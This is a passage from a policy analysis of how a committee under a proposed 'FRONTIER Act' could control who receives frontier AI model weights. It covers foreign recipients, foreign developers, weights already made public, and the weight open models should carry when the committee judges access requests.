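A committee created by American law could tell an American developer whom to supply in any country. It would have much less control once a foreign holder had the weights. Its inspectors could not enter a French laboratory without permission from the laboratory and probably the French government. The committee could make that permission a condition of delivery and ask the French authorities to enforce the terms under their own law. If they refused, it could instead offer hosted access on servers in the United States.

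Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The FRONTIER Act covers developers operating in American "interstate or foreign commerce", so it could apply to a Chinese company that sells to American customers. The United States could fine the company's American business or shut down its service in the country, but could not force it to refuse a customer in Brazil. Several governments could agree to recognise one another's refusals, but a requester could still try a developer in a country outside the agreement.

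The committee could not control weights that are already public. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could stop the developer from distributing its model, and would bind people who knew of the order and acted in concert with the developer. It would probably not cover a stranger who had downloaded the weights earlier and ran them alone. Khan notes a similar gap in OpenAI's blueprint, under which developers must report incidents that they cannot observe once the weights are released.

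Public models also affect how a committee should judge a new one. The FRONTIER Act does not count information as a catastrophic risk if people can find much the same information from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer could not excuse dangerous answers merely by pointing to an open model that already gives them. This would partly prevent each release from justifying the next. When a hospital or security firm asks to use a closed model, however, the committee should take open models into account, because a refusal protects nobody if the same ability is already free to download.
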